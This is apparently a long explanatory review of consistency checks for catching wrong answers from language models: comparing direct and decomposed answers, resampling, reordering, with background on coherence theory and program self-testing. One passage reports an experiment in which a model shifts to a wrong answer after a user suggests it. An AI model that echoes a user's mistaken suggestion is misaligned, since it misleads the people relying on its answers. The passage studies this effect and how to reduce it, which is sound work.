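When errors are shared, a wrong direct answer has a match two times in three, and agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.4. Someone who accepted every agreed answer would be wrong 24 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for someone who ran no check. The bound also becomes nearly useless, because it shows only that the error rate is at least 7.5 percent when the true rate is 30 percent.

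Precision is higher in the second case, even though the check is much worse, because shared errors never enter the flagged group. They lower recall, which equals 1 − *s*/*e*₁, but precision depends only on the mix of answers within the flagged group.

A small change to the first case isolates this effect. Suppose that on a share *c* of the questions, both versions lead the model through the same process and must produce the same answer, right or wrong. On the rest, errors are independent as before. All disagreements come from these other questions, so precision stays at 58 percent for any *c*. Recall is 97 percent times 1 − *c*. If the two versions share a process on half of the questions, recall falls to just under 50 percent, and agreed answers are right 79 percent of the time. If they share it on three quarters, recall falls to 24 percent.

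A company that reviews only the flagged answers would see the same precision in all of these situations and could easily miss the loss of recall. To measure recall, it would also have to review some of the answers that passed.

Two methods can struggle with the same questions and still form a good check. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, with each method right 95 percent of the time, and half are hard, with each right 45 percent of the time. Both methods fail mostly on the hard half. But if their wrong answers are still spread evenly over ten possibilities, disagreement flags 95 percent of each method's wrong answers, and agreed answers are right 97 percent of the time. The check does worse in the shared-error case mainly because the methods give the same wrong answer, not because they find the same questions hard.

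How far agreement can be trusted depends on the number of plausible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so two wrong answers always match. If each breakdown gives the right answer 70 percent of the time and errors are independent, agreed answers to such questions are right 84 percent of the time. Disagreement then flags 70 percent of wrong answers (recall), and 50 percent of the answers it flags are wrong (precision).

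System designers sometimes assume that models err independently and seldom settle on the same wrong answer. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *The Six Sigma Agent*, which describes a system where several models vote on each small step of a business task. Under this assumption, if each of five models is wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.12 percent of the time. With up to thirteen votes, they report 3.4 errors per million steps.

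Patel and colleagues also give a formula for correlated errors, which treats a share of the cases as if one model cast all the votes. They put the correlation between models from different families at about 0.08. At that level, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.4 percent, and adding more voters barely changes it. They acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the models share.

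### Programs that are consistently wrong

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty when they tried to test ordinary programs without knowing the right outputs. One option is to write a second program and compare the two, but Warmbrand (2003) warns in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that a mistake common among programmers may well appear in both. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld instead compared a single program's outputs with each other.

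Their best-known test is for linear functions, which satisfy *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for all inputs. On the whole numbers, these are the functions that multiply by a constant. The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs the program on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks whether the first two outputs add up to the third. It then repeats the check with new numbers.

A program that should multiply by 6 but multiplies by 7 always passes a check that *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*), because 7*x* + 7*y* = 7(*x* + *y*), even though every output except the one at zero is wrong. Passing shows only that the program is close to some linear function, which may not be the intended one.

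In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues define a function's distance from linearity as the share of inputs on which it differs from the nearest linear function. They cite Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's result that the test's failure rate is at least 2/9 of this distance, in any finite system of numbers with a suitable kind of addition. If the test fails on 1 percent of random pairs, the program therefore differs from some linear function on at most 4.5 percent of inputs. For functions that turn strings of bits into a single bit, Bellare and colleagues proved the stronger result that the distance is no larger than the failure rate.

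In an example by Coppersmith, a program with a systematic error passes most checks of whether its outputs for two numbers add up to its output for their sum. The program rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3, in arithmetic that wraps around after some larger multiple of 3. It passes on 4 and 5, because they round to 3 and 6, which add up to 9, and their sum, 9, is unchanged. It fails on 4 and 4, because 3 + 3 is 6 but 8 rounds to 9. In general, it fails only if both inputs are one above a multiple of 3 or both are one below, which is true of 2/9 of random pairs. It passes on the other 7/9, although it differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs.

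To show that a program computes the right linear function, a tester needs a correct value that doesn't come from the program. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) gives an example for a program *P* that should multiply *n*-digit binary numbers by a known constant *b*. The tester can compute *b* × 2ⁿ without the program by writing *n* zeros after *b* in binary. It then checks that *P*(*x*) + *P*(2ⁿ − *x*) equals *b* × 2ⁿ for random values of *x*. A program that multiplies by 7 instead of 6 fails the first check.

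Together with the addition test, this check has at least a 3/4 chance of catching a program that is wrong on at least an eighth of its inputs. That takes 96 rounds of the new check and about 1,200 of the addition test, however many possible inputs there are. Devadas and Rubinfeld also give a version for a tester who doesn't know *b*. It runs nearly the same checks but takes the value for 2ⁿ from the program itself, so it can show only that the program is close to linear.

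The same property can also correct errors. Warmbrand explains how to do this for a program that finds the remainder of *x* after division by a fixed number. The corrector splits *x* into a random number *r* and *x* − *r*, runs the program on both parts and adds the results. If the program is wrong on one fifth of its inputs, each split gives a wrong total at most two fifths of the time, so the most common total over many splits is almost certainly right.

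This decomposition makes errors nearly independent by design. Each part, taken alone, is a random input, so a fault that affects only *x* is unlikely to make the total wrong. Questions in ordinary language rarely allow this. For example, nobody can split the question of which countries founded the European Union into a random pair of unrelated questions whose answers add up to the list. Different decompositions of one question usually depend on some of the same facts, so their errors aren't independent.

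### When witnesses agree

Philosophers have studied agreement between unreliable sources as part of a debate about coherence, meaning how well a set of statements fits together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that several rather unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently. False witnesses have many false stories to choose from and would be unlikely to pick the same one. The ten wrong answers in the first case above correspond to these false stories.

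Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility to begin with. Olsson (2002) proved in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that Lewis was right under the usual definitions of independence and credibility. Laurence BonJour had argued in 1985 that independence was enough and that agreement could create credibility from nothing.

If neither of two witnesses' reports alone changes the probability of a claim, each witness must be equally likely to make their report whether the claim is true or false. By Bayes' rule, each report then multiplies the odds by 1. If the witnesses are also independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one report doesn't help us predict the other, we can multiply the two factors together, which leaves the odds unchanged. The same holds for any number of such witnesses, so their agreement doesn't make the claim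 more probable.

A little credibility changes the result considerably. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 20 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Each report multiplies the odds that the named suspect is guilty by 2.25. One report raises the probability of guilt from 10 to 20 percent, two matching reports raise it to 36 percent, and five raise it to about 87 percent. If the witnesses named the culprit only 10 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, five matching reports would leave the probability at 10 percent.

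*Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) uses a murder case to illustrate that reports can fail to be independent in more than one way. One witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but this means little if the witnesses agreed on a story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and the last two inferred the rest.

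A disagreement check can fail in both of these ways. If the model's direct answer is in its context while it works through the sub-questions, that answer can influence the others, as when witnesses confer. Separate conversations prevent this, but the answers may still agree because they rely on the same false belief, like reports that all derive from one sighting.

Even among independent and partly reliable sources, the story that fits together better is not always the more probable one. Bovens and Hartmann derive a formula for the probability that a whole story is true after *n* sources have each reported one part of it:

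*P** = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ)

Here *aᵢ* is the probability, before any reports, that exactly *i* parts of the story are false. The number *x* is the rate at which a source reports something false divided by the rate at which it reports something true, so a smaller *x* means a more reliable source.

Two invented stories each have three parts and a 10 percent chance of being entirely true before any reports. Story A has a 20 percent chance that exactly one part is false and a 70 percent chance that all three are false. Story B has a 90 percent chance that exactly two parts are false. Sources then report all three parts of each story. If sources are twice as likely to report a part when it is true as when it is false, story A is more likely to be entirely true, at 35 percent against 31 percent. If they are ten times as likely, story B is more likely, at 92 percent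 against 83 percent.

A score based only on how well the parts of a story fit together must rank these two stories the same way in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2005) uses this idea in a general proof. Olsson reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, about two witnesses who make identical reports. So a disagreement check can't turn a consistency score into a probability of being right without some information about how reliable each version is and how their errors are related.

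### What defenders of coherence reply

Some philosophers reject the assumptions behind these proofs. Michael Huemer published the first argument against BonJour's claim in 1997 but later changed sides. *Weak bayesian coherentism* (Huemer, 2007) derives a condition under which two agreeing sources can raise the probability of what they report even though neither is credible alone. In 2011, Huemer proposed that a source lacks credibility if its report provides no support for a claim when the other source fails to confirm it, and agreement between such sources can still raise the claim's probability.

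This weakens the original objection, but it relies on a broader definition of a source without credibility. Under Huemer's definition, if agreement makes the claim more probable, then a single report already makes it somewhat more probable, because the other source might confirm it. Lewis would have counted that as a little credibility.

Other defenders accept the proofs and argue that coherence is still useful. Roche argues in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* that coherence implies some increase in the probability of truth, though the increase may be small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that the more coherent of two sets of statements was usually the more probable one, for almost all established measures of coherence. The impossibility proofs need only one counterexample, so they are compatible with a rule that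 works most of the time.

Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, argue that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing. They propose a new measure of coherence and report that it tracks the truth better than earlier ones. Their case is strongest when the sources are independent, as when different research teams measure melting glaciers, rising seas and warmer surface water. Agreement between two answers from one language model is much weaker evidence, because the same training produced both.

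The critics and defenders disagree less about incoherence than about coherence. Olsson argues that coherence supports truth at best in a very weak sense, and notes that a well-made novel can be highly coherent and still untrue, but also holds that incoherence among our beliefs is often a good reason to revise them.

### Consistent models and reliable answers

Researchers use consistency to support two claims. The first is that models that contradict themselves less are more accurate on average. The second is that when a particular model contradicts itself, the answer it gave is more likely to be wrong than its other answers. A disagreement check works only if the second claim is true, but some of the most striking evidence concerns only the first.

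Across twelve models, Bottman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a model's overall consistency and its overall accuracy. Fluri and colleagues found that a chess program contradicted itself less often when it searched more positions before evaluating one. Neither result shows that an individual contradiction indicates a wrong answer.

Some correlation between consistency and accuracy across models follows from logic alone. A model that is always right, however a question is phrased or broken down, can't contradict itself, and a model that contradicts itself on most questions must make many errors. Between those extremes the correlation may not hold, as it didn't for the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's study.

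Four invented models show that either claim can be true without the other.

| Model | Direct answers right | Disagreement rate | Recall | Right answers flagged | AUROC of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| C | 80% | 40% | 100% | 25% | 0.88 |
| D | 70% | 30% | 90% | 4% | 0.93 |

Model A is more consistent and more accurate than model B, so consistency ranks the two correctly. But within each model, the check flags right and wrong direct answers equally often, so a user would do as well by flagging answers at random. This doesn't violate the earlier bound, because when the check flags a right direct answer, the decomposed answer is wrong.

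The check flags most of the mistakes that models C and D make, but someone who used it to choose between them would pick the worse one. Model C gives better direct answers than model D but contradicts itself more often because it is bad at working through sub-questions.

Combining results from several models can make a check that only picks out the weaker model seem to pick out individual wrong answers. For example, if models A and B each answer 100 questions and the check flags 50 of the 200 answers, 17 of the flagged answers might be wrong (34 percent), compared with 33 of the 150 unflagged ones (22 percent). The flags then seem to help identify wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.56, but only because more of them fall on the weaker model. A fair test has to compare right and wrong answers from the same model.

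## Comparing a direct answer with one built from sub-questions

Madhwal and colleagues tested on nine models whether disagreement picks out the wrong answers within each one. They published the results in February 2026 and call their method disagreement-based abstention. It has four steps for each question:

1. The model answers the whole question, which gives the direct answer.
2. The same model works through a fixed plan of sub-questions, which gives the decomposed answer.
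3. A second model, the judge, compares the two answers and reports whether they state the same facts.
4. If they do, the user gets the direct answer. If they don't, the user gets "I don't know".

The decomposed answer never replaces the direct one, even when it is better.

The researchers ran the second step in two ways. In assistive prompting, the model receives all the sub-questions in one prompt and answers them in one reply. In incremental prompting, it receives each sub-question in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in but without the original question or the rest of the plan. In a final call, the model then receives all the sub-answers and answers the original question from them.

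Each plan is a short program. Every line contains one sub-question, a name that later lines can use to refer to its answer, and the type of answer expected, such as a number or a list. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the plans or converted ones that came with the benchmarks, and the researchers then checked every plan by hand.

The 1,433 questions came from six benchmarks (Bamboogle, CRAG, FRAMES, HotpotQA, Mintaka and MuSiQue), and each took several facts to answer. The models had to answer from memory. They ranged from three small open models, such as Mistral 7B, to three leading commercial models of 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

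### How well disagreement finds wrong answers

The researchers compared their check with two that require less computation. In the first, they followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and flagged the answer if the model replied no. In the second, they used a prompt that allowed the model to reply "I don't know" and included fifteen worked examples. In four of these, the reply was "I don't know" to a question that the same model had previously got wrong.

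The table shows results for three of the models, averaged over the six benchmarks. The last row, calculated from the models' error rates, gives the scores for flagging every answer.

| Check | GPT-5.1 F1 | GPT-5.1 AUROC | Llama 3.3 70B F1 | Llama 3.3 70B AUROC | Qwen3-8B F1 | Qwen3-8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
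| Direct against assistive | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Direct against incremental | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Flag everything | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Disagreement had a higher F1 than asking "Are you sure?" in 17 of the 18 pairings of these models with a benchmark, mainly because it caught more errors. On Bamboogle, for example, asking "Are you sure?" flagged only 37 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, while disagreement flagged 90 percent.

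For weak models, the F1 scores make the check look better than it is. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 75 to 88 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark, so flagging every answer would have given a slightly higher average F1 than the check did. The AUROC of 0.75 for Qwen3-8B is better evidence that disagreement separates its wrong answers from its right ones.

The exception among the 18 pairings was GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where the model often gave the same wrong answer directly and through sub-questions. Asking "Are you sure?" had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for disagreement. Flagging answers that failed either check raised the AUROC to 0.81, so the two checks caught different mistakes. Across all six benchmarks, combining the checks raised GPT-5.1's average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.76 but lowered the averages for the other two models, because it flagged too many of their right answers.

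The assistive check used 5.64 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and the incremental check used 5.89 times as many. Asking "Are you sure?" used only 1.26 times as many. Most of the extra tokens in the assistive check were input, and the models wrote only about 2.5 times as much text. Since providers usually charge less for input than for output, the bill would rise less than the token count. These figures don't include the work of checking the plans by hand.

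### What changes as models improve

Sub-questions made the weaker models much more accurate. With assistive prompting, Qwen2.5-72B went from 32 to 59 percent on Bamboogle, and Llama 3.3 70B from 46 to 72 percent. Assistive prompting changed GPT-5.1's accuracy by only −1.2 to +3.2 percentage points, and incremental prompting lowered it on five of the six benchmarks. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models carry out the necessary steps on their own.

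They also argue that decomposition becomes a better way to diagnose a model's answers as it stops improving them, but the AUROCs in the table don't support this. Disagreement separated right from wrong answers best for Llama 3.3 70B and slightly worse for GPT-5.1 than for Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three. Decomposition no longer improved GPT-5.1's answers, but it still helped detect wrong ones.

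The argument relies on a different measure, which the researchers call the reliability multiplier. Among the direct answers that were right, it is the number that matched the decomposed answer divided by the number that didn't. It was usually between 1 and 4 for the smallest models but reached 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka.

The multiplier measures how often right answers are agreed on, so it does not mean that agreed answers are 50 times as likely to be right. A model that always agreed with itself would have an infinite multiplier, however many mistakes it made. A user needs to know what share of agreed answers are right. On Mintaka, that share was about 90 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 86 percent of the time overall.

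The more useful figure can be calculated from the published results. GPT-5.1 answered 53.9 percent of the MuSiQue questions correctly when asked directly. Its direct and assistive answers agreed on 64.9 percent of the questions, and its multiplier was 5.3. The two answers therefore agreed in 5.3 of every 6.3 cases where the direct answer was right, or 45.3 percent of all questions. Subtraction gives the other entries.

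| GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue | Answers agree | Answers differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 45.3% | 8.6% | 53.9% |
| Direct answer wrong | 19.6% | 26.5% | 46.1% |
| Total | 64.9% | 35.1% | 100% |

About 70 percent of the agreed answers were right (45.3 ÷ 64.9). About 76 percent of the flagged answers were wrong, and the check caught 58 percent of all errors. A user who accepted only agreed answers would get replies to about two thirds of the questions, and 30 percent of those replies would be wrong, compared with 46 percent without the check.

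The decomposed answer matched 84 percent of the right direct answers and 43 percent of the wrong ones, so by Bayes' rule, agreement roughly doubled the odds that an answer was right. This is much closer to the factor of 1.4 in the earlier invented case of shared errors than to the factor of 23 in the case of independent errors.

### Is it better than asking the same question again?

Sampling several answers to the original question takes about as much computation as decomposing it and doesn't require a plan. Madhwal and colleagues report that checking for disagreement caught four to five times as many errors as resampling, but that result depends on a lenient rule for accepting an answer. They sampled seven direct answers and flagged the question only if no answer appeared at least four times.

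If a model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, that answer will pass a test requiring at least four matching answers out of seven on 71 percent of attempts. If the test required six matching answers, the wrong answer would pass only 16 percent of the time, and a right answer that the model gives 90 percent of the time would still pass 85 percent of the time.

The researchers also adjusted the threshold for four models on three of the benchmarks. The best threshold was always six or seven matching answers, and the gap narrowed considerably.

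| Model | Resampling F1 | Disagreement F1 | Resampling AUROC | Disagreement AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Disagreement kept a large lead only on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only leading commercial model in this comparison, resampling was slightly better by both measures, though an AUROC difference of 0.03 could easily be chance with 698 questions. The F1 comparison slightly favours resampling because the researchers chose its thresholds on the same questions they used to score it. The AUROC comparison also favours it because a count from one to seven produces fewer ties than a yes or no.

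Bottman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the two methods on other models. Their questions split into two steps, so getting one direct and one decomposed answer took three calls to the model, as many as sampling the whole question three times. For twelve models without a built-in reasoning mode, the match between direct and decomposed answers predicted correctness better than agreement among even ten sampled chains of thought, on all four benchmarks. However, this analysis pooled the twelve models, and a signal can score well on pooled data by picking out the weaker models. On two of the benchmarks, the entropy of the sampled answers did better than both.

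For five reasoning models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, sampling three answers to the whole question was more informative than decomposing it. This may be partly because the researchers took each two-step plan, along with the answer to its first step, from the model's own reasoning and asked the model to redo only the second step. A mistake in the first step could therefore make both answers wrong.

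Combining the methods worked better than resampling alone. Within individual models, adding the decomposition to three samples raised the average AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16 for the ordinary models and by 0.05 to 0.13 for the reasoning models, depending on the benchmark. Bottman and colleagues call this an equal-cost comparison, but the combination needs the calls for both methods, and they didn't test whether using the extra calls for more samples would have helped as much. With ten samples instead of three, the gain for reasoning models fell to between 0.01 and 0.05 and was not clearly above zero on two of the four benchmarks.

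The two signals were only weakly correlated (0.39), which explains why they work well together.

### Why a flag doesn't supply the right answer

When the two answers differ, the one built from sub-questions can seem more trustworthy because its steps are visible, and sometimes it is right. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked how many more career home runs the player with the best slugging percentage in 1954 had than the first African American in Major League Baseball. Its direct answer was 142. Using sub-questions, it identified the players as Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson, subtracted 141 from 660 and got the correct answer, 519.

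Such cases were the minority. When GPT-5.1's direct and assistive answers differed, both were wrong 67 percent of the time. In 15 percent of cases only the decomposed answer was right, and in 18 percent only the direct answer was. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same split. Switching to the decomposed answer after every disagreement would have introduced about as many errors as it removed. The exact shares are uncertain because this breakdown doesn't quite match the main results. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, it implies that 82 percent of flagged answers were wrong, whereas the main results give 75 percent.

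Madhwal and colleagues attribute the cases where both answers were wrong to missing knowledge. If a model lacks a fact, it may make up one answer when asked directly and another when asked in steps. Decomposition doesn't supply the missing fact, but disagreement between the two answers can reveal that it is missing.

Cases where only the decomposed answer is right have a different cause. A model can know every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark that tests each step of a multi-step question separately, measured this across several models. When the models had answered every step of a question correctly, they still got the full question right only about 60 percent of the time when asked it directly. But answering in steps lets errors accumulate. By the fourth step, models that relied on their own earlier answers were wrong 33 percent of the time, 4.7 percentage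 points more than models given the correct earlier answers.

A model can also reach the right answer without knowing the facts that justify it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates and separately tested whether they knew a fact that ruled out the wrong one and a fact that supported the right one. For a DeepSeek model at a low setting, only 62 percent of the correct choices came with correct answers to both tests. In the other cases, the model may have relied on shortcuts, such as a familiar association between a name and a topic. A disagreement check would tend to flag these answers. A user might reasonably want that, but the flags count as false alarms on every benchmark.

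### Keeping the sub-questions apart

Sub-answers are a better check on a direct answer if they can't be influenced by whatever led it astray. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured how much separation helps. Working mostly at Anthropic with a model related to Claude 1.3, they added a sentence to each multiple-choice question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They then compared three ways of reasoning:

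- In ordinary chain of thought, the model wrote out its steps and then answered.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single reply, with the suggestion in view.
- In factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a new context that contained neither the original question nor the suggestion.

| Method | Accuracy without a suggestion | Drop after a wrong suggestion |
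|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question into parts did not by itself protect the model from the suggestion. With everything in one context, the model was even more easily swayed than with ordinary chain of thought. Factored decomposition helped because it hid the suggestion, but some influence remained, perhaps because the model sees the original question again when it combines the sub-answers.

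Answering the sub-questions separately also made the final answer depend more on the reasoning steps. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning, the final answer changed 34 percent of the time with factored decomposition and 10 percent of the time with chain of thought. This matters for a disagreement check because a model that doesn't use its sub-answers can repeat its initial answer.

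Accuracy fell by about four points, partly because some sub-questions made no sense out of context. A second kind of bias, in which the correct option in all the worked examples was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods, so separation doesn't help against every influence. The experiments also used only one model, which is now old.

Incremental and assistive prompting show the same trade-off in a disagreement check. When GPT-5.1 answered the MuSiQue sub-questions in separate calls, the check caught 60 percent of its errors, compared with 58 percent when all the sub-questions were in one prompt. But it also wrongly flagged 24 percent of the right answers, up from 16 percent. The benchmark questions contained no misleading suggestions, so separate calls had little benefit, and losing context did more harm. Separate calls would probably be more useful when a user mentions a suspected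 diagnosis while asking about symptoms.

### Checks with another referee or another kind of question

*Decompose and Compare Consistency* (Yang, Yan and Agrawal, 2024) compared direct and decomposed answers before Madhwal and colleagues did, using models that answer questions about pictures. One model wrote sub-questions about the picture, and the model under test answered them. A referee then answered the original question from those replies, and the method accepted the direct answer if it matched the referee's.

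They tried two referees, the tested model, which received the picture, and a separate language model that received only text, so the picture couldn't mislead it in the same way. A third version used both and added more sub-questions if they disagreed. The check labelled each answer "reliable" or "unreliable", so its Brier score is the share of answers it misjudged. The table gives this share for the versions with two rounds of sub-questions, averaged over six benchmarks. The second column shows the result of trusting every answer.

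| Model under test | Trust everything | Best older method | Model as its own referee | Text-only referee | Both referees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 50.1% | 34.3% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.4% |
| Idefics2 8B | 40.2% | 35.6% | 31.0% | 32.5% | 30.5% |
| InternVL 1.5 25.5B | 32.1% | 27.6% | 27.0% | 30.9% | 29.1% |

The weakest model, LLaVA, needed an outside referee, probably because it couldn't reason well from its own sub-answers. The strongest, InternVL, did best as its own referee. Yang and colleagues conclude that the choice of referee should depend on the model's strength. That is plausible, but they tested only three models, and for the middle one the best two versions differed by just half a percentage point. The improvement over older methods was also almost zero for the strongest model. Unlike the plans in the later study, these sub-questions didn't have to be equivalent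 to the original question, so a mismatch didn't prove an error.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, split statements instead of questions. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and judges whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. One of their examples has a father and daughter riding a lawn mower as the premise and "two men cut grass by hand" as the hypothesis. The hypothesis breaks down into small claims, such as that there are two people, that both are men, and that they are cutting grass by hand. The model judges each claim separately, and its judgments should fit its verdict on the whole:

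- If the premise supports the hypothesis, it must support every claim.
- If the premise contradicts the hypothesis, it must contradict at least one claim.
- If the premise leaves the hypothesis open, it must leave at least one claim open and contradict none.

The second rule has exceptions. If the premise is that exactly one of Ann and Bob is outdoors, it contradicts "Ann and Bob are outdoors" but neither "Ann is outdoors" nor "Bob is outdoors" on its own. Such cases are probably rare here because the premises were descriptions of photographs.

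All six models broke the rules more often when their verdict on the whole was wrong. But the check worked least well on GPT-4o, the most consistent model, which broke the rules on only 25 percent of its wrong verdicts and 10 percent of its right ones. Since GPT-4o was right 88.5 percent of the time, only about a quarter of the verdicts flagged this way would have been wrong. Llama 3 8B was slightly less accurate but broke the rules on 59 percent of its wrong verdicts, so the check would have been much more useful for it. Srikanth and Rudinger favour the more consistent of two equally accurate models, but consistency on wrong answers makes errors harder to detect.

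In all six models, verdicts built from the separate judgments were 2 to 9 percentage points less accurate than verdicts asked for directly. As with GPT-5.1's sub-questions, the separate judgments were useful for checking a direct verdict but not for replacing it.

### Newer models and AI agents

The models in these experiments are all at least several months behind the best of late 2026. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions whose answers are probabilities. The test relies on the law of total probability. For example, if the records in a prompt suggest a 70 percent chance that a news source is careful, and its claim is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful and 50 percent likely if it is careless, then the claim must be 78 percent likely to be true overall (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Potash asked the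 model for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared its direct estimate with the one calculated from its other answers.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost perfectly consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. The other five models had larger gaps, mostly on questions that described the evidence in words such as "usually" or required several linked claims to be true. When the prompt gave every number, all seven models were nearly consistent on plain calculations, but some still had gaps on questions about linked claims.

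Within every model, larger gaps between the two estimates went with less accurate direct estimates, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62, so the pattern can't be a result of mixing strong and weak models. Potash points out that part of it follows from logic, because if two estimates are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. The best models also had few large gaps for the check to detect. Out of 130 comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol had two and Claude Opus 5.5 had four.

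Which estimate was less accurate depended on the model. When the two estimates differed widely, Gemini 3.8 Flash's calculated estimate was closer to the truth than its direct one 64 percent of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the calculated estimates were worse on average. A rule for resolving disagreements that works for one model could therefore make another's answers less accurate.

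Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see which gaps persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gap mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained under every wording, so asking again would not remove it.

For AI agents, which use tools over many steps, the closest evidence comes from repeating whole tasks instead of splitting them. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions ten times each by searching and reading documents. When an agent's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82 to 87 percent of its answers were right, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, that fell to between 41 and 65 percent. The best measures of variation detected wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78,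 about the same range as the disagreement check on questions answered from memory.

Some of this effect reflects question difficulty. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, consistency no longer predicted correctness for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it still did for the other three models. As with decomposition, variation between runs was more useful for deciding when to abstain than for finding a better answer. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it to 87 or 88 percent for three of the models, but left about 40 to 45 percent of the questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same rule raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

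The kind of variation matters too. In a smaller experiment with 19 tasks and six models, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that agents succeeded 90 percent of the time when they used the same sequence of tools across runs and 61 percent of the time when they didn't. Differences in the details passed to each tool had no clear relation to success. A check that compared every word of the agents' actions would therefore raise many false alarms.

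Comparing different agents instead of several runs of one agent doesn't guarantee independent evidence either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents may agree because similar training histories lead them to make the same mistakes.

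## Asking the same thing in a different order

Reordering a question produces an equivalent version without breaking it into sub-questions. Only the order of the facts, the options or the two things being compared changes, so the correct answer either stays the same or reverses predictably. Most studies of reordering report how much a model's average accuracy changes. For a disagreement check, it matters more whether answers that change when the order does are wrong more often than answers that stay the same.

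### The order of words in a text

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, any other order must give the same result. For two events A and B,

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. Suppose that 40 percent of the two-word texts in a collection begin with "red" and half of those end with "car". Reading forwards, the probability of "red car" is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. If 25 percent of all the texts end with "car", then 80 percent of those must begin with "red", because 0.25 × 0.8 is also 0.20. If a model reading backwards put that last figure at 60 percent, it would give "red car" a probability of 0.15, and at least one of the four probabilities would have to be wrong.

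Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that this holds for texts of any length in any fixed order. They then tested whether the rule holds in trained models by training 27 GPT-2 models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. The models came in three sizes and learned to predict tokens forwards, backwards or in a fixed scrambled order, with three random starting points for each combination of size and order.

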